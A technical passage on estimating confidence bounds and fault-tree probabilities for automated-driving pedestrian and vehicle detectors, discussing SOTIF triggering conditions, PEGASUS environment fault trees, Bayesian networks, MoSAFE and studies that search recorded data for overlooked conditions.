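The last two columns differ mainly because one holds an upper limit and the other an average. After a test with no misses, the 95% point of the beta distribution is almost identical to the classical bound. Given the prior, the Bayesian estimate is the probability that the detector misses the next pedestrian, so it is a natural value to enter for a basic event, but an analyst who has to defend a limit needs the bound.

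The prior matters most when there are few failures or none. Betschinske and colleagues discuss Jeffreys' prior, a standard choice that puts more weight near zero than the uniform prior does. It lowers the 95% point after a clean test from 3.0/n to about 1.9/n without any new evidence about the detector. They recommend the uniform prior unless somebody can justify another one. But the uniform prior isn't neutral either, since it gives only a 0.1% probability that the detector misses fewer than one pedestrian in 1,000. That seems too pessimistic for a product after years of development.

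Conservative Bayesian inference tries to avoid inventing a full prior. In the version by Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, the assessor states only a probability θ that the system meets an engineering goal ε, plus a floor below which no failure probability can realistically go. Many priors fit these statements. The method finds the one that gives the lowest confidence in the claim. After a clean test, this worst case puts probability θ exactly at the goal and the rest just above the claimed bound p, so the confidence is

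θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n].

Suppose the goal is at most one miss in 100,000 encounters, and the claim is that the miss rate is at most 0.3%. An assessor who was 90% sure before testing that the detector meets the goal needs about 250 encounters without a miss to be 95% confident of the claim. One who was 50% sure needs about 980, close to the classical 1,000, and one who was 10% sure needs about 1,700. Justifying the prior confidence θ then takes most of the effort. Zhao and colleagues suggest using simulations, verification of simple safety subsystems and the record of similar products, but none of these obviously supports 90% for a learned detector.

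The method is also very sensitive to failures. To claim at most 4.12 deaths per billion miles after one fatality, a uniform prior requires 1.15 billion miles, and the conservative method with θ = 0.9 requires 3.9 billion. After a fatality, the worst-case prior places the 90% belief at the lowest possible failure rate, which Zhao and colleagues set at 10⁻¹⁵ per mile. A car that safe would almost never have had the fatality, so the single death is strong evidence against the favourable belief. No amount of failure-free driving can support a claim better than ε. Zhao and colleagues also warn against reusing a worst-case prior for a different question, such as the expected failure rate, because the answer can be too optimistic.

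### Several bounds in one tree

The probability of the glare cut set in the pedestrian tree is the product of three numbers: the radar's miss probability, the share of encounters with low sun, and the detector's miss probability in glare. If an engineer has a 95% upper bound for each, the product of the bounds is guaranteed only 85% confidence, because each bound has up to a 5% chance of being too low and the chance that at least one is too low can reach 15%. Betschinske and colleagues give the rule in ISO 21448 for two terms, a confidence of at least 1 − (α₁ + α₂). With 20 inputs at 95% each, the guaranteed confidence falls to zero. To keep 95% with ten inputs, each needs a 99.5% bound, which raises the clean-test formula from 3.0/n to 5.3/n.

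The actual confidence may be much higher, because the inputs are unlikely to all lie near their upper limits. For two independent channels, each with 1,000 clean encounters and a uniform prior, the product of the 95% bounds is 9 × 10⁻⁶, and the probability that the true product lies below this is more than 99%. Multiplying bounds can therefore be too optimistic or too conservative, depending on the tree. Carrying the whole distribution of each input through the model, as Werling and colleagues do, avoids this problem. However, the confidence level doesn't account for errors in the structure of the tree. If the radar and camera tend to miss the same pedestrians, the product is wrong even if each miss rate is measured accurately.

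Putze and colleagues find related faults in how ISO 21448 breaks down a risk acceptance criterion. The standard's example writes the acceptable rate of harm as

A = R · P(E | HB) · P(C | E) · P(S | C),

where R is the tolerable rate of a hazardous behaviour HB, E is a scenario in which that behaviour can do harm, C is the failure of anyone to control the situation, and S is harm of a given severity. Solving for R gives the rate to test against.

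Their first objection is that the later factors omit necessary conditions. The probability of severe injury in an uncontrolled situation depends on what the car did wrong, so it should be conditional on HB and E as well as on C. The formula also covers only one hazardous behaviour. If three behaviours can lead to the same harm and each is allowed the full rate A, the total may be three times the acceptable rate. Finally, the example assumes the three probabilities are known from field data, but they can depend on the system itself. Putze and colleagues give the example of ice falling from a lorry and hitting the car. A car that works only in traffic jams, or that drives mostly on motorways, will be behind lorries more often.

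They propose adding up all combinations of triggering condition T, hazardous behaviour B and hazardous event E that can lead to the harm H:

P(H) ≤ Σ P(T) · P(B | T) · P(E | B, T) · P(H | E, B, T).

This sum has the same form as adding up the cut sets of a fault tree and can overcount in the same way. It holds only if harm never arises outside the listed combinations. Each factor also needs its own evidence for the particular system, so the sum shows how much must be measured. The standard does not require any of this work. Putze and colleagues point out that its binding clauses allow purely qualitative evaluation of every risk, even though its example acceptance criteria are mostly quantitative. Its initial risk evaluation also omits exposure and reduces severity and controllability to a yes or no, which they regard as a step back from ISO 26262.

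### Why frames are not separate trials

All the formulas so far assume independent trials, but video frames are not independent, because detections and misses come in long runs. If a camera films 1,000 pedestrians for 60 frames each, most of the 60,000 images add little information. Putting n = 60,000 into the formula would therefore give a bound of 0.005%, which is too low.

Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of observations in each group and r is the correlation between observations in the same group. With 60 frames per pedestrian and a correlation of 0.9, the design effect is 1 + 59 × 0.9 = 54.1. The 60,000 frames are then equivalent to about 1,100 independent trials, and the bound returns to roughly 0.3%. The correction is approximate for rare events, and r can't be estimated from a test without misses. Counting encounters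 from the start is simpler and also fits the definition of a missed detection. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) likewise count each decision of a safety monitor as one trial, however many sensor readings went into it, and still call independence an approximation at best.

Encounters can also be correlated. If the 1,000 pedestrians came from 50 drives with 20 on each, those on the same drive shared the weather, the streets and the state of the windscreen. Even a correlation of 0.1 within a drive cuts the 1,000 encounters to the equivalent of about 345 independent ones and raises the bound to almost 0.9%. More drives in more places would lower the bound far more than longer drives on the same roads.

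### Unrepresentative samples, thin data and wrong labels

A bound on the miss rate applies only to the mix of scenes in the test. A thousand encounters in dry daylight without a missed detection give no direct evidence about fog, and the formula does not show that fog is missing from the test. Splitting the data by condition, as Werling and colleagues do when several channels share a known cause of failure, can address this but leaves little data for each condition.

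If 50 of the 1,000 clean encounters took place in fog, the bound for fog alone is 5.8%, and the bound for the other 950 is 0.32%. Weighting the two by their shares gives 0.59%, which is about twice the bound from the pooled data and is guaranteed to hold with only 90% confidence. The pooled bound is lower because it relies on the sample having the right share of fog. A fault tree with a separate branch for fog must use the 5.8% bound unless more fog data is collected. Collecting data on rare conditions through ordinary driving is slow. If 2% of encounters happen in glare, getting the 299 clean encounters needed earlier would take about 15,000 encounters overall.

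Test results also depend on an accurate record of who was there. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) describes perception tests as a comparison between the detector and a reference system that observes the same scene. The reference may also miss people, probably the same dark or half-hidden figures that the detector finds difficult. Suppose the detector finds all 1,000 pedestrians that the reference records, but misses 10 of another 20 that the reference overlooks. The test shows no misses, but the true rate is 10 in 1,020, or about 1%, more than three times the bound. The opposite error, such as labelling a poster as a pedestrian, makes the detector look worse than it is. That error usually comes to light when someone checks the failures, but a pedestrian missed by both systems produces no recorded failure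 to check.

Labelling is even harder when the system's own action changes what happens next. Salako and Muhammad point out that if a safety monitor makes the car brake and no crash follows, the recording does not show whether braking was necessary. Somebody has to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise, and their statistical model does not include errors in that reconstruction. They do study logs that record a failure but not whether it was a false alarm or a miss. Such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic claims even when the assessor tries to use them conservatively. In their illustration, a monitor makes 50,000 decisions in one narrow set of conditions, with two false alarms and two misses. An analyst building a fault tree cannot use two in 50,000 as the miss rate per encounter, because in most of those decisions there may have been nothing to miss.

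### Evidence after retraining

A retrained network may handle fog better and cyclists worse, so the old bound may not hold for it. Zhao and colleagues calculate how much evidence from one version of a whole car supports a safety claim about the next. In their example, version A has driven 69 million miles without a fatality. With 90% prior confidence that A meets its goal, this is enough to claim with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as human drivers. If the assessor is certain that version B is no worse than A, B needs no further miles. If the assessor is 99% certain, B needs 19 million more, and at 80% it needs about 170 million, well over what A needed.

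This last, seemingly paradoxical result arises because the model includes prior confidence that A meets the engineering goal, but for B only prior confidence that it is no worse than A. Additional clean miles by A can make it harder to argue for B, because the longer A's record, the more the worst-case prior shifts towards A having been nearly perfect and the update having made performance worse.

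Engineers can test a new detection network more cheaply by running it on the old recordings and counting its misses directly. Betschinske and colleagues describe such replay as common practice and consider it sound when only the software has changed. A new camera, or the same camera in a new position, requires new recordings, and old recordings become less relevant as traffic changes. The recordings also lose their value as a test once developers have learned from them, so Werling and colleagues advise restricting the development team's access to them.

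Repeated testing makes a false pass more likely. If a detector's miss rate is just above the acceptable limit and retraining doesn't improve it, five attempts on fresh data give it a 23% chance of passing a test at 95% confidence at least once. A pass on the fifth attempt is therefore weaker evidence than a pass on the first, and readers of the safety argument need to know about the four earlier attempts.

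### Miles driven by whole fleets

The best-known calculation of this kind concerns deaths instead of missed detections. In the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) started from the US rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. By the clean-test formula, automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they are no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. Showing a 20% improvement would take about 11 billion miles if the test must also have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement that large. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test driving before release, at least for deaths and injuries.

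*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises RAND and others for relying on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The 275-million-mile figure does not depend on this approximation, but the larger figures do. Kalra and Paddock recommend it only when they expect more than 30 failures. With a single death, their approximate formula would require 243 million miles to show a rate below the human one, while the exact bound requires 435 million.

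Fleets have since grown much larger. The robotaxi company Waymo reports more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. An analysis described by Quartz (2026) covered over 220 million miles to the end of March, so the fleet added roughly 50 million in three months. At that pace, it would drive 275 million miles in less than a year and a half. Waymo's total does not by itself meet the 2016 requirement, which assumes no deaths and an unchanged system. The cars also drove these miles in service, after the decision to let them drive alone.

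The evidence on injuries is now strong. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human benchmarks would predict, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or worse, a difference of 55. This implies about 58 serious crashes for human drivers over the same distance and about three for Waymo. The exact 95% upper bound for three events is 7.8, or 13% of 58. Chance is very unlikely to explain this gap, though the calculation treats the human benchmark as exact. Quartz reports analysts' objections that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance and that catastrophic crashes are rare. An analyst can use these figures to check a top event such as "car injures someone", but not to estimate the probability of the detector's basic event, because a crash count combines the effects of perception, planning and other people's behaviour over many software versions.

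### Learning from near misses and from harder tests

Counting failures treats a pedestrian detected at the last moment the same as one detected 100 metres away, but extreme value analysis uses the difference. Engineers measure how close each encounter came to failure, for example by how many metres remained between the first detection and the last point at which the car could stop. They fit a distribution to the smallest margins and extrapolate to zero. Betschinske and colleagues report that Åsljung and colleagues estimated collision rates from ordinary driving in this way. The results agreed with traffic statistics and needed far less driving than a calculation based on failure-free tests, but they depended heavily on the measure of closeness. A learned detector may also miss a person in an unusual costume at every distance, and engineers could not predict this from the margins in ordinary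 encounters.

Importance sampling makes difficult scenes more common in the test, then weights the results to correct for this. The earlier detector misses one pedestrian in 100 in glare and one in 10,000 otherwise. In a simulation of 10,000 ordinary encounters, 2% of them in glare, it would miss about three pedestrians. If half of the encounters had glare instead, it would miss about 50. Weighting each miss in glare by 0.02/0.5 = 0.04 and each other miss by 0.98/0.5 = 1.96 brings the estimate back to about 3 in 10,000, with less random error.

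Importance-sampling weights correct only for the conditions the engineers chose to vary, and only if the engineers know how common those conditions are. A good sampling distribution is hard to choose when a scene has dozens of variables. Simulated camera images may also fail to reproduce what makes the real detector miss objects, and a larger simulation would not correct the resulting error. Betschinske and colleagues found no published use of importance sampling to shorten road tests, and judged that none of the methods they reviewed could fully replace driving on real roads.

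## How are fog, glare and other triggering conditions drawn into the tree?

The pedestrian tree has a single triggering condition, low sun, which an inhibit gate connects to the camera's detector. A real car meets dozens, and the analyst has to decide where each one belongs in the tree. Neurohr (2023), in *Evaluating Causal Effects of SOTIF Triggering Conditions*, gives fog, glare, twilight and potholes as examples. Zhu (2025), in *Systematic Approach Towards Safety of the Intended Functionality*, adds the behaviour and interactions of things around the car. For example, someone who steps into the road away from a crossing can be a triggering condition even in perfect weather.

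The environment fault tree provides a procedure for including fog, glare and other triggering conditions. Kramer, Neurohr and colleagues developed it in PEGASUS, a German research project on testing automated cars. *Identifikation und Quantifizierung von Automationsrisiken für hochautomatisierte Fahrfunktionen* (Böde, Büker and colleagues, 2019) gave the first long account of it. The example was the Highway Chauffeur, a Level 3 system that existed only as a concept. It drives on German motorways at up to 130 km/h, changes lanes and brakes in emergencies, but does not handle roadworks, slip roads or extreme weather.

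The PEGASUS group started from the system's design and expert knowledge rather than relying on accident records, because these show only what is dangerous for human drivers. Reflections from a metal crash barrier, for example, can interfere with a radar but seldom trouble a person.

### From keywords to a tree

The team first draws the system's functional units and the information that flows between them. It then brainstorms with a list of keywords, a technique the group adapted from the chemical industry's hazard and operability studies.

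In one round of brainstorming, the team considers the behaviour of the whole vehicle. They combine each basic scenario with each basic manoeuvre and apply keywords such as "no", "less", "too late" and "stopped too soon". For example, applying "too late" to approaching a slower car means that the automated vehicle brakes too late. The team records the effect, any further circumstances needed for harm, and the resulting hazard, which later becomes a top event. These results hardly depend on the system's internal design, so a team working on another system for the same roads can reuse them.

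The team then applies the keywords to the input, computation and output of every functional unit. For example, "outdated", applied to the object list, means positions that lag behind the real ones. The team traces each deviation up to the vehicle, and returns to the first table if it finds a behaviour not yet listed there. It also notes which conditions in the surroundings could trigger the deviation and how well a human driver would cope with them. If human drivers would struggle too, the condition may not be a new source of risk, but the group warns against dropping it for that reason alone, because a crash that a human driver would also have had still counts towards the risk acceptance criterion.

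The tree starts from one hazard in one scenario. The analyst works back from the actuators to the sensors and adds a node for every internal signal that could deviate. Each deviation may come from a random hardware fault, a design or specification fault, or an error from the previous component. If a design or specification fault causes a deviation only under certain conditions, the analyst adds an inhibit gate. At the sensors, these conditions depend on how each sensor works. They include raindrops and glare for the camera, metal reflections for the radar, and poorly reflecting objects for the lidar.

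One of the group's scenarios begins in fog, which impairs the lidar. The car then enters a tunnel, where poor light impairs the cameras. A much slower car pulls in from the left, outside the front radar's field of view. As a tree, the scenario could look like this:

```
Car does not react to a slow car cutting in
└─ AND
   ├─ INHIBIT, while there is fog
   │  └─ lidar misses the slow car
   ├─ INHIBIT, while the light in the tunnel is poor
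   │  └─ cameras miss the slow car
   └─ INHIBIT, while the slow car is off to the side
      └─ front radar misses the slow car
```

The analyst next reduces the tree to its environmental conditions and keeps the logic that connects them. In this example, that leaves fog AND tunnel AND a cut-in from the side. The analyst uses a common cause analysis to check whether one condition contributes to several branches. The analyst also rewrites the conditions in a fixed vocabulary for roads, weather and traffic, which can add gates. For instance, "poor visibility" might become fog OR heavy rain OR spray. The reduction also removes hardware faults, so the tree no longer includes the combination of fog and a failed camera. An analyst who wants environmental conditions and hardware faults in one tree needs a different construction.

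The last step is to put the conditions in order. An AND gate does not show which input comes first, but the order can determine whether anything goes wrong. If the slow car pulls in well before the tunnel, the cameras can still see it. The team therefore assigns each condition to one or more scenes in a sequence, with fog throughout and the tunnel before the cut-in. Engineers can then test the resulting scenario on a track or in a simulator.

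### Exposures and error rates

To quantify the tree, the analyst gives each condition i two numbers. The exposure e is the probability of meeting the condition. The error rate m is the probability that, when the condition is present, the resulting error passes up the tree. If nobody knows the error rate, the analyst sets it to 1. For a scenario Z with minimal cut sets j, the probability of the hazard is then at most

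B = P(Z) · Σⱼ Πᵢ (mᵢ · eᵢ),

where the product runs over the conditions in a cut set and the sum over all cut sets. ISO 21448 uses a different word for e. As Putze and colleagues point out, it speaks of the "occurrence" of a triggering condition, without formally defining it, and keeps "exposure" for scenarios in which the hazard can lead to harm.

Suppose a slow car cuts in outside the radar's view once every ten hours (an invented figure), and the hazard arises if both the lidar and the cameras miss the car. Fog impairs the lidar, and either a tunnel entrance or darkness impairs the cameras. Nobody has yet tested the cameras at tunnel entrances.

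| Condition | Share of cut-ins (e) | Error rate (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Tunnel entrance | 0.005 | 1 (unknown) |
| Darkness | 0.3 | 0.01 |

The cut set of fog and tunnel entrance contributes 0.1 × 0.01 × 1 × 0.005 = 5 × 10⁻⁶. The cut set of fog and darkness contributes 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.3 = 3 × 10⁻⁶. The sum is 8 × 10⁻⁶ per cut-in, so B is 8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour at 0.1 cut-ins per hour.

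The group sorts such results into four classes, with example limits at 10⁻⁷, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³ per hour. A table combines the class with the severity of the harm to show how strong the countermeasures must be. The table leaves out controllability because the people in an automated car have little control over it.

The PEGASUS group's original method defines exposure as the probability that a condition occurs in an hour of driving. Multiplying the probabilities for fog and a tunnel tends to overstate the risk, because the product includes hours in which the fog lifted before the car reached the tunnel. The example avoids this by using shares of encounters instead.

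The same formula can be run backwards. Suppose a regulator allows at most 10⁻⁷ per hour for this hazard. The method divides the allowance equally among the cut sets, so each may contribute 10⁻⁷ / (2 × 0.1) = 5 × 10⁻⁷ per cut-in. Dividing by the exposures gives limits on the products of the error rates:

- fog and tunnel entrance: 5 × 10⁻⁷ / (0.01 × 0.005) = 0.01, compared with 0.1 now
- fog and darkness: 5 × 10⁻⁷ / (0.01 × 0.3) ≈ 0.00017, compared with 0.001 now

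A lidar that missed one slow car in 100 in fog, instead of one in 10, would satisfy both limits, even if the cameras failed at every tunnel entrance. The team could also exclude fog from the operational design domain, which removes both cut sets as long as the car reliably recognises fog. Such a change can alter the system enough that the team has to repeat the analysis from the start.

### Is the result really an upper bound?

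The PEGASUS group presents B as an upper bound on the probability of the hazard. Adding up the cut sets, choosing generous exposures and setting unknown error rates to 1 all err on the safe side, but multiplying the exposures does not, because it assumes that the conditions occur independently.

If fog occurs in 1% of hours and darkness in 30%, multiplying the two gives 0.3%. But if 60% of the fog comes at night, they coincide in 0.6% of hours, twice the supposed maximum. In the example, this would raise B from 8 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. Two conditions can't coincide more often than the rarer one occurs, which gives a guaranteed limit. But using that limit for both cut sets would raise B about 64-fold, mostly because it allows for fog at every tunnel entrance. It is better to multiply the share of fog by the share of foggy encounters that happen in darkness, 0.01 × 0.6. This keeps the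 tree but requires data on the combination.

Dependent error rates can distort the estimate more. The cameras' error rate of 0.01 might come from clear nights, but fog impairs cameras too, especially when it scatters headlamp light. If the cameras missed half of the slow cars in foggy darkness, this cut set would contribute 0.006 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 3 × 10⁻⁴, and B would be 38 times its original value. The common cause analysis should reveal that fog affects both sensors, but the formula has no term for this shared effect.

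The formula also assumes that the conditions are independent of the scenario, although drivers may cut in more often where lanes end before a tunnel. It further assumes that the listed cut sets cover every way the hazard can arise, but they omit even the cameras' ordinary misses. If the cameras miss one slow car in 1,000 in good light, the combination of fog and an ordinary miss adds about 10⁻⁶ per cut-in, an eighth of the original sum. The result is therefore an estimate that is cautious only in some respects.

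De Gelder, Elrofai and colleagues (2021), in *Risk Quantification for Automated Driving Systems in Real-World Driving Scenarios*, object that the method does not say how to estimate its probabilities. They are largely right, because the PEGASUS group recommends representative driving data, exposure catalogues or expert judgement but gives no procedure for deriving probabilities from them. De Gelder and colleagues instead count scenarios in recorded drives and simulate the system's response.

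They also object that the method leaves out a human who could take over. This matters little for a missed car, since a miss triggers no request to take over, but more for thick fog, which the system may detect in time to hand over control.

Neurohr has since turned to models that allow for dependence. In *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (2025), Gansch, Putze, Neurohr and colleagues argue that a tree restricts the analyst too much. A causal Bayesian network is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. Each node has a table giving its probabilities for every combination of its causes' states. In such a network, one condition can affect several others and can have more than two states, such as sun, cloud, rain and snow.

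Gansch and colleagues compared the two models on a made-up but realistic system with two sensors. Small or hidden objects impair one sensor, while dense traffic and distance impair the other. Dense traffic also hides more objects, which the network can represent but their fault tree cannot. Without dense traffic, the combined system would never miss an object according to the tree, whereas misses would become only about 3.6 times rarer according to the network. The network also allows for sensors that fail without a listed cause, so the link between traffic and hidden objects explains only part of this difference.

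Their second example concerns the error rates themselves. In an invented dataset, a camera misses fewer objects in bright light, but only because brightness tends to come with better weather. For any given mix of weather, high brightness makes detection worse. An engineer who trusted the correlation and brightened the images would raise the miss rate from 5.5% to 5.66%, while shifting them towards medium brightness would lower it to 5.39%. An error rate taken from road recordings can therefore be correct as a frequency and still lead engineers to the wrong remedy. Using the network prevents this mistake only if the experts who draw its arrows have included the weather.

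### A tree that produces requirements

*Fault Tree-Based Derivation of Safety Requirements for Automated Driving*, by Schönemann, Winner and colleagues, presents a fault tree without probabilities for driverless cars that park themselves in a garage with help from the garage's sensors. It sets nine safety goals, each with an ASIL. Preventing collisions with people is rated ASIL C, with other vehicles ASIL B, and with objects ASIL A.

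The top event is the violation of a safety goal, and an OR gate divides it into failures to sense, plan or act. Sensing fails if the system is wrong about an object's state (its position, size or speed), its existence or its class. Planning ranges from choosing a destination to setting the exact path, and acting covers steering, shifting, accelerating and braking. Schönemann and colleagues turn each branch into a requirement that the failure not happen.

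Some of these requirements are precise, such as a sensor range of 27.51 metres. This covers the worst case, in which an automated car meets a manually driven one head-on, each at 30 km/h. The automated car travels 4.2 metres before it starts to brake, and the human driver, who reacts more slowly, travels 14.2 metres. Braking at 8 m/s² takes each car another 4.3 metres, and the range includes a safety margin of half a metre. The limit on position errors comes from parking a car 2 metres wide, mirrors included, in a space 2.30 metres wide. This leaves 15 centimetres on each side, which the group splits equally, allowing 7.5 centimetres for errors in the car's own position and 7.5 centimetres for errors in the object's.

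The tree yields only one requirement for weather and light, which is that the system must detect objects under "all possible environment conditions" in the parking area. No real detector can meet this requirement, and testers can't tell from it which conditions to try. The requirement for missed and false objects is just as vague, since it calls for rates that depend on the ASIL but gives no figures. Leaving the weather and light conditions unspecified does less harm in a garage, which is mostly sheltered from fog and low sun, than it would on a motorway.

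### Error patterns over time

Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, put patterns of errors over time into the nodes of the fault tree, whereas an error rate in the environment fault tree reflects only whether each miss happens. Their method, MoSAFE, starts with the vehicle's behaviour and works back to the detector.

In Czarnecki and Kuwajima's main example, a car at 15 m/s approaches a stationary vehicle. It plans to brake gently, at 1 m/s², and to stop five metres short after 15 seconds, or 150 time steps. If it fails to detect the vehicle, it stops braking and may even accelerate. Once it detects the vehicle again, it can brake at up to 8 m/s² to make up for the interruption. They calculate that the interruptions must add up to at least 1.97 seconds before a collision is possible. A crash in the highest severity class, S3, is possible only above 3.57 seconds.

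The next question is which errors could interrupt braking for that long. The tracker keeps an object in its list for several frames after the last detection, so it can hide the detector's misses but never adds to them. For a collision, the detector must therefore miss the vehicle in at least 19 of the 150 frames. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, because many sequences with 19 misses are harmless. The resulting tree is a single chain:

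```
Braking is interrupted in at least 19 of 150 steps
└─ Tracker loses the vehicle in at least 19 of 150 steps
   └─ Detector misses the vehicle in at least 19 of 150 frames
```

Limiting the probability of the bottom event also limits that of the top event if the model of the car is right. To check the model, Czarnecki and Kuwajima adapted it to a real driving system with a learned lidar detector, running in a detailed simulator. In this version the car normally stopped within 56 frames, and the model predicted that 16 consecutive missed frames would be safe. They deleted detections at the worst moment and repeated each test 100 times. There were no collisions with 23 missed frames, collisions in 17% of runs with 24, and collisions in every run with 27. The model's limit was conservative, mainly because it was based on the car accelerating as hard as possible while detections were missing.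 The simulator's limit of 23 frames is less certain, since 100 runs without a collision are still compatible with a collision rate of up to 3%.

MoSAFE includes fog among the conditions that affect the sensor's input, along with factors such as the other vehicle's appearance. Engineers divide these conditions into separate groups, such as foggy nights, foggy days and clear nights. They measure how often the error pattern occurs in each group, multiply that rate by how often the car encounters those conditions, and add up the results. Because foggy nights are a separate group, engineers don't have to assume that fog and darkness are independent. But separate groups require a lot of data. Ten yes-or-no conditions give 1,024 groups, and showing that the pattern's probability is below 1% in each would take about 306,000 encounters in total without a failure.

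Czarnecki and Kuwajima doubt that engineers need to identify triggering conditions, which ISO 21448 requires them to do. A detector may miss an object because of image noise or some feature of the background that nobody can describe, and engineers can measure its failure rate in each group without knowing the cause. This argument holds for estimating risk if the test data represent each group well, but it is weaker for reducing risk. An engineer who knows that low sun causes the misses can add a sun shield or another sensor, and they accept that knowing the cause may help in this way.

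MoSAFE also needs human-interpretable signals between components, such as a list of objects, and these may be missing when one network does most of the driving.

Of the three trees, only the environment fault tree identifies the combination of fog, tunnel and cut-in as a scenario to test. The valet parking tree covers the widest range of failures, including poor route planning and unintended steering, and turns them into requirements before there is a detector to measure. Only MoSAFE shows how long a detector can lose an object before a crash becomes possible, and how severe the crash could be.

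MoSAFE could also improve the probabilities in the environment fault tree. An analyst could define a pattern in which the lidar and cameras both lose the slow car for too long, and measure how often it occurs in fog at tunnel entrances. The measured probability would replace the product of the two error rates, so the analyst would no longer have to assume that the sensors fail independently.

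## How do engineers look for triggering conditions that nobody listed?

The trees in the last section contain fog, tunnels and sudden cut-ins because somebody had already thought of them. In PEGASUS, this happened during a brainstorming session with keywords. Drawing the tree does not produce new conditions. Zhu points out that the example cause tree in ISO 21448, which closely resembles a fault tree, starts from triggering conditions the analyst has already identified. Engineers therefore need other ways to find conditions, and a way to estimate how many they have still missed.

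### Randomness, lack of knowledge and ignorance

*System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* (Gansch and Adee, 2023), written at the car supplier Bosch, distinguishes three kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty is the randomness that remains even in a correct probabilistic model, such as whether a pedestrian will step into the road in the next minute. Epistemic uncertainty is a lack of knowledge that engineers are aware of. For example, they may know that a detector misses people in glare but have only 300 encounters from which to estimate how often. Ontological uncertainty is complete ignorance of something relevant, which is therefore missing from the model.

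They illustrate this with a universe that seems to contain two planets. An astronomer can record where the planets appear and estimate the probability of finding one in a given place. More observations make the estimate more accurate. But if an undiscovered third planet starts to disturb the other two, the astronomer has to change the model itself.

In a fault tree, the probability of a basic event represents aleatory uncertainty, and a confidence bound on that probability represents epistemic uncertainty. Ontological uncertainty has no basic event, because an analyst cannot define a condition that nobody has thought of, count it, or decide which gate it belongs under. Werling and colleagues distinguish only two kinds of uncertainty. Gansch and Adee add ontological uncertainty because it needs a different remedy, which is for engineers to study the driving environment more thoroughly, watch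 cars in use and extend the model.

They also try to represent ignorance in a Bayesian network. In their example, 60% of the objects a camera system meets are cars, 30% are pedestrians and 10% are "unknown". The system reports nothing for 4.5% of the cars and pedestrians and for 70% of the unknown objects, so it overlooks about 11% of all objects. Nearly two thirds of those it overlooks are unknown ones. The numbers are only illustrative, but the difficulty is that unknown objects contribute most to the result, and nobody has measured how common they are.

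### The Bosch lidar study

Adee, Gansch and colleagues searched recorded data for triggering conditions that experts had left out, in *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023, first presented in 2021). Adee's doctoral thesis, *Model Based System Analysis Techniques to Determine Propagation Paths of Functional Insufficiencies* (2023), extends the work. The test car had four lidars on the corners of its roof and a neural network trained to detect other cars, and it drove mostly on European motorways. Both publications report a dataset of about 20,000 labelled instances, but they also report 199,645 data points from motorways and 863 from towns, so the true size is unclear.

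The team counted a miss whenever a labelled car had no matching detection. The resulting miss rates are per labelled car, so an analyst could not use them as the probability of a miss per encounter.

Experts first drew a Bayesian network of likely causes. Three of them affect misses directly: occlusion, when something blocks the view of a car; truncation, when a car is partly outside the sensor's field of view; and reflections from the road. Weather affects the light and the wetness of the road, which in turn affect reflections. The team then filled in the probabilities by counting:

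P(miss | conditions) = missed cars under these conditions / all cars under these conditions.

Adee did this separately for each cell of a grid around the test car, with cells 20 metres long and 10 metres wide. The detector missed largely occluded cars far more often than fully visible ones. Reflections made very little difference. Rain raised the miss probability only slightly, perhaps because the data contained only light rain. Truncated cars were too rare to support a conclusion.

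The team then looked for scenes that this network explained badly. They learned the probabilities from a random 80% of the data and tested them on the other 20%, repeating this for several random splits. For each car in the test data, they looked up the network's probability for the actual outcome. A miss of a fully visible car, for example, is improbable. They called an outcome surprising if no more than 5% of the training data had outcomes at least as improbable, with an adjustment for ties. They flagged a scene if more than 5% of its outcomes were surprising. On average, this selected 3.68% of the test scenes, few enough for experts to inspect. The threshold makes little allowance for chance, since one surprising outcome is enough to flag a scene with ten cars.

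The experts examined 62 scenes flagged for misses. They suggested new conditions in 33 and attributed the other 29 to chance. They named traffic density and vehicle dimensions 20 times each, and vehicle activity (whether a car was parked, stopped or moving) 11 times. Rarer suggestions included cars loaded on a trailer (five times) and construction (twice). They also found labelling errors in the test data in eight cases.

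The team added some of these conditions to the network and counted the flagged scenes again. They also tried removing truncation.

| Change to the network | Change in flagged scenes | Experts' conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic density affects misses | −24.52% | Accepted |
| Traffic density affects occlusion | −49.50% | Accepted |
| Traffic density affects reflections | +7.82% | Rejected |
| Motorway or town affects misses | −4.20% | Inconclusive |
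| Vehicle activity affects misses | +29.02% | Rejected |
| Truncation no longer affects misses | +0.45% | Inconclusive |

The comparison of motorways with towns was inconclusive because less than 0.5% of the data came from towns. The team did not retest vehicle dimensions, although the experts had named them as often as traffic density.

Dense traffic makes both occlusion and misses more likely, so the original estimate for occlusion included some of the effect of traffic. Adee corrected for this by averaging over the traffic densities t in the whole dataset:

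P(miss if occluded) = Σ P(miss | occluded, t) · P(t).

In one cell, 40 to 60 metres along the road and 30 to 40 metres to the side, the correction raised the miss probability for largely occluded cars from 0.79 to 0.95. Adee warns that with a limit of 0.8, engineers who used the uncorrected figure might have wrongly accepted the system. The uncorrected figure is still correct as a frequency, as in the camera brightness example in the last section, so an analyst can multiply 0.79 by the observed share of largely occluded cars. The corrected figure is for predicting the effect of a change, such as moving a sensor.

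The study shows that this kind of search can find an ordinary condition that experts overlooked, but it is weaker evidence that the search can find rare ones. A random split puts similar scenes into the training and test data, and a condition that never occurs in the recordings cannot cause a flag. Adee also accepts that the network may remain incomplete after several rounds. For instance, traffic density might affect misses only through a variable that nobody has included.

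### Enumerating conditions from the way sensors work

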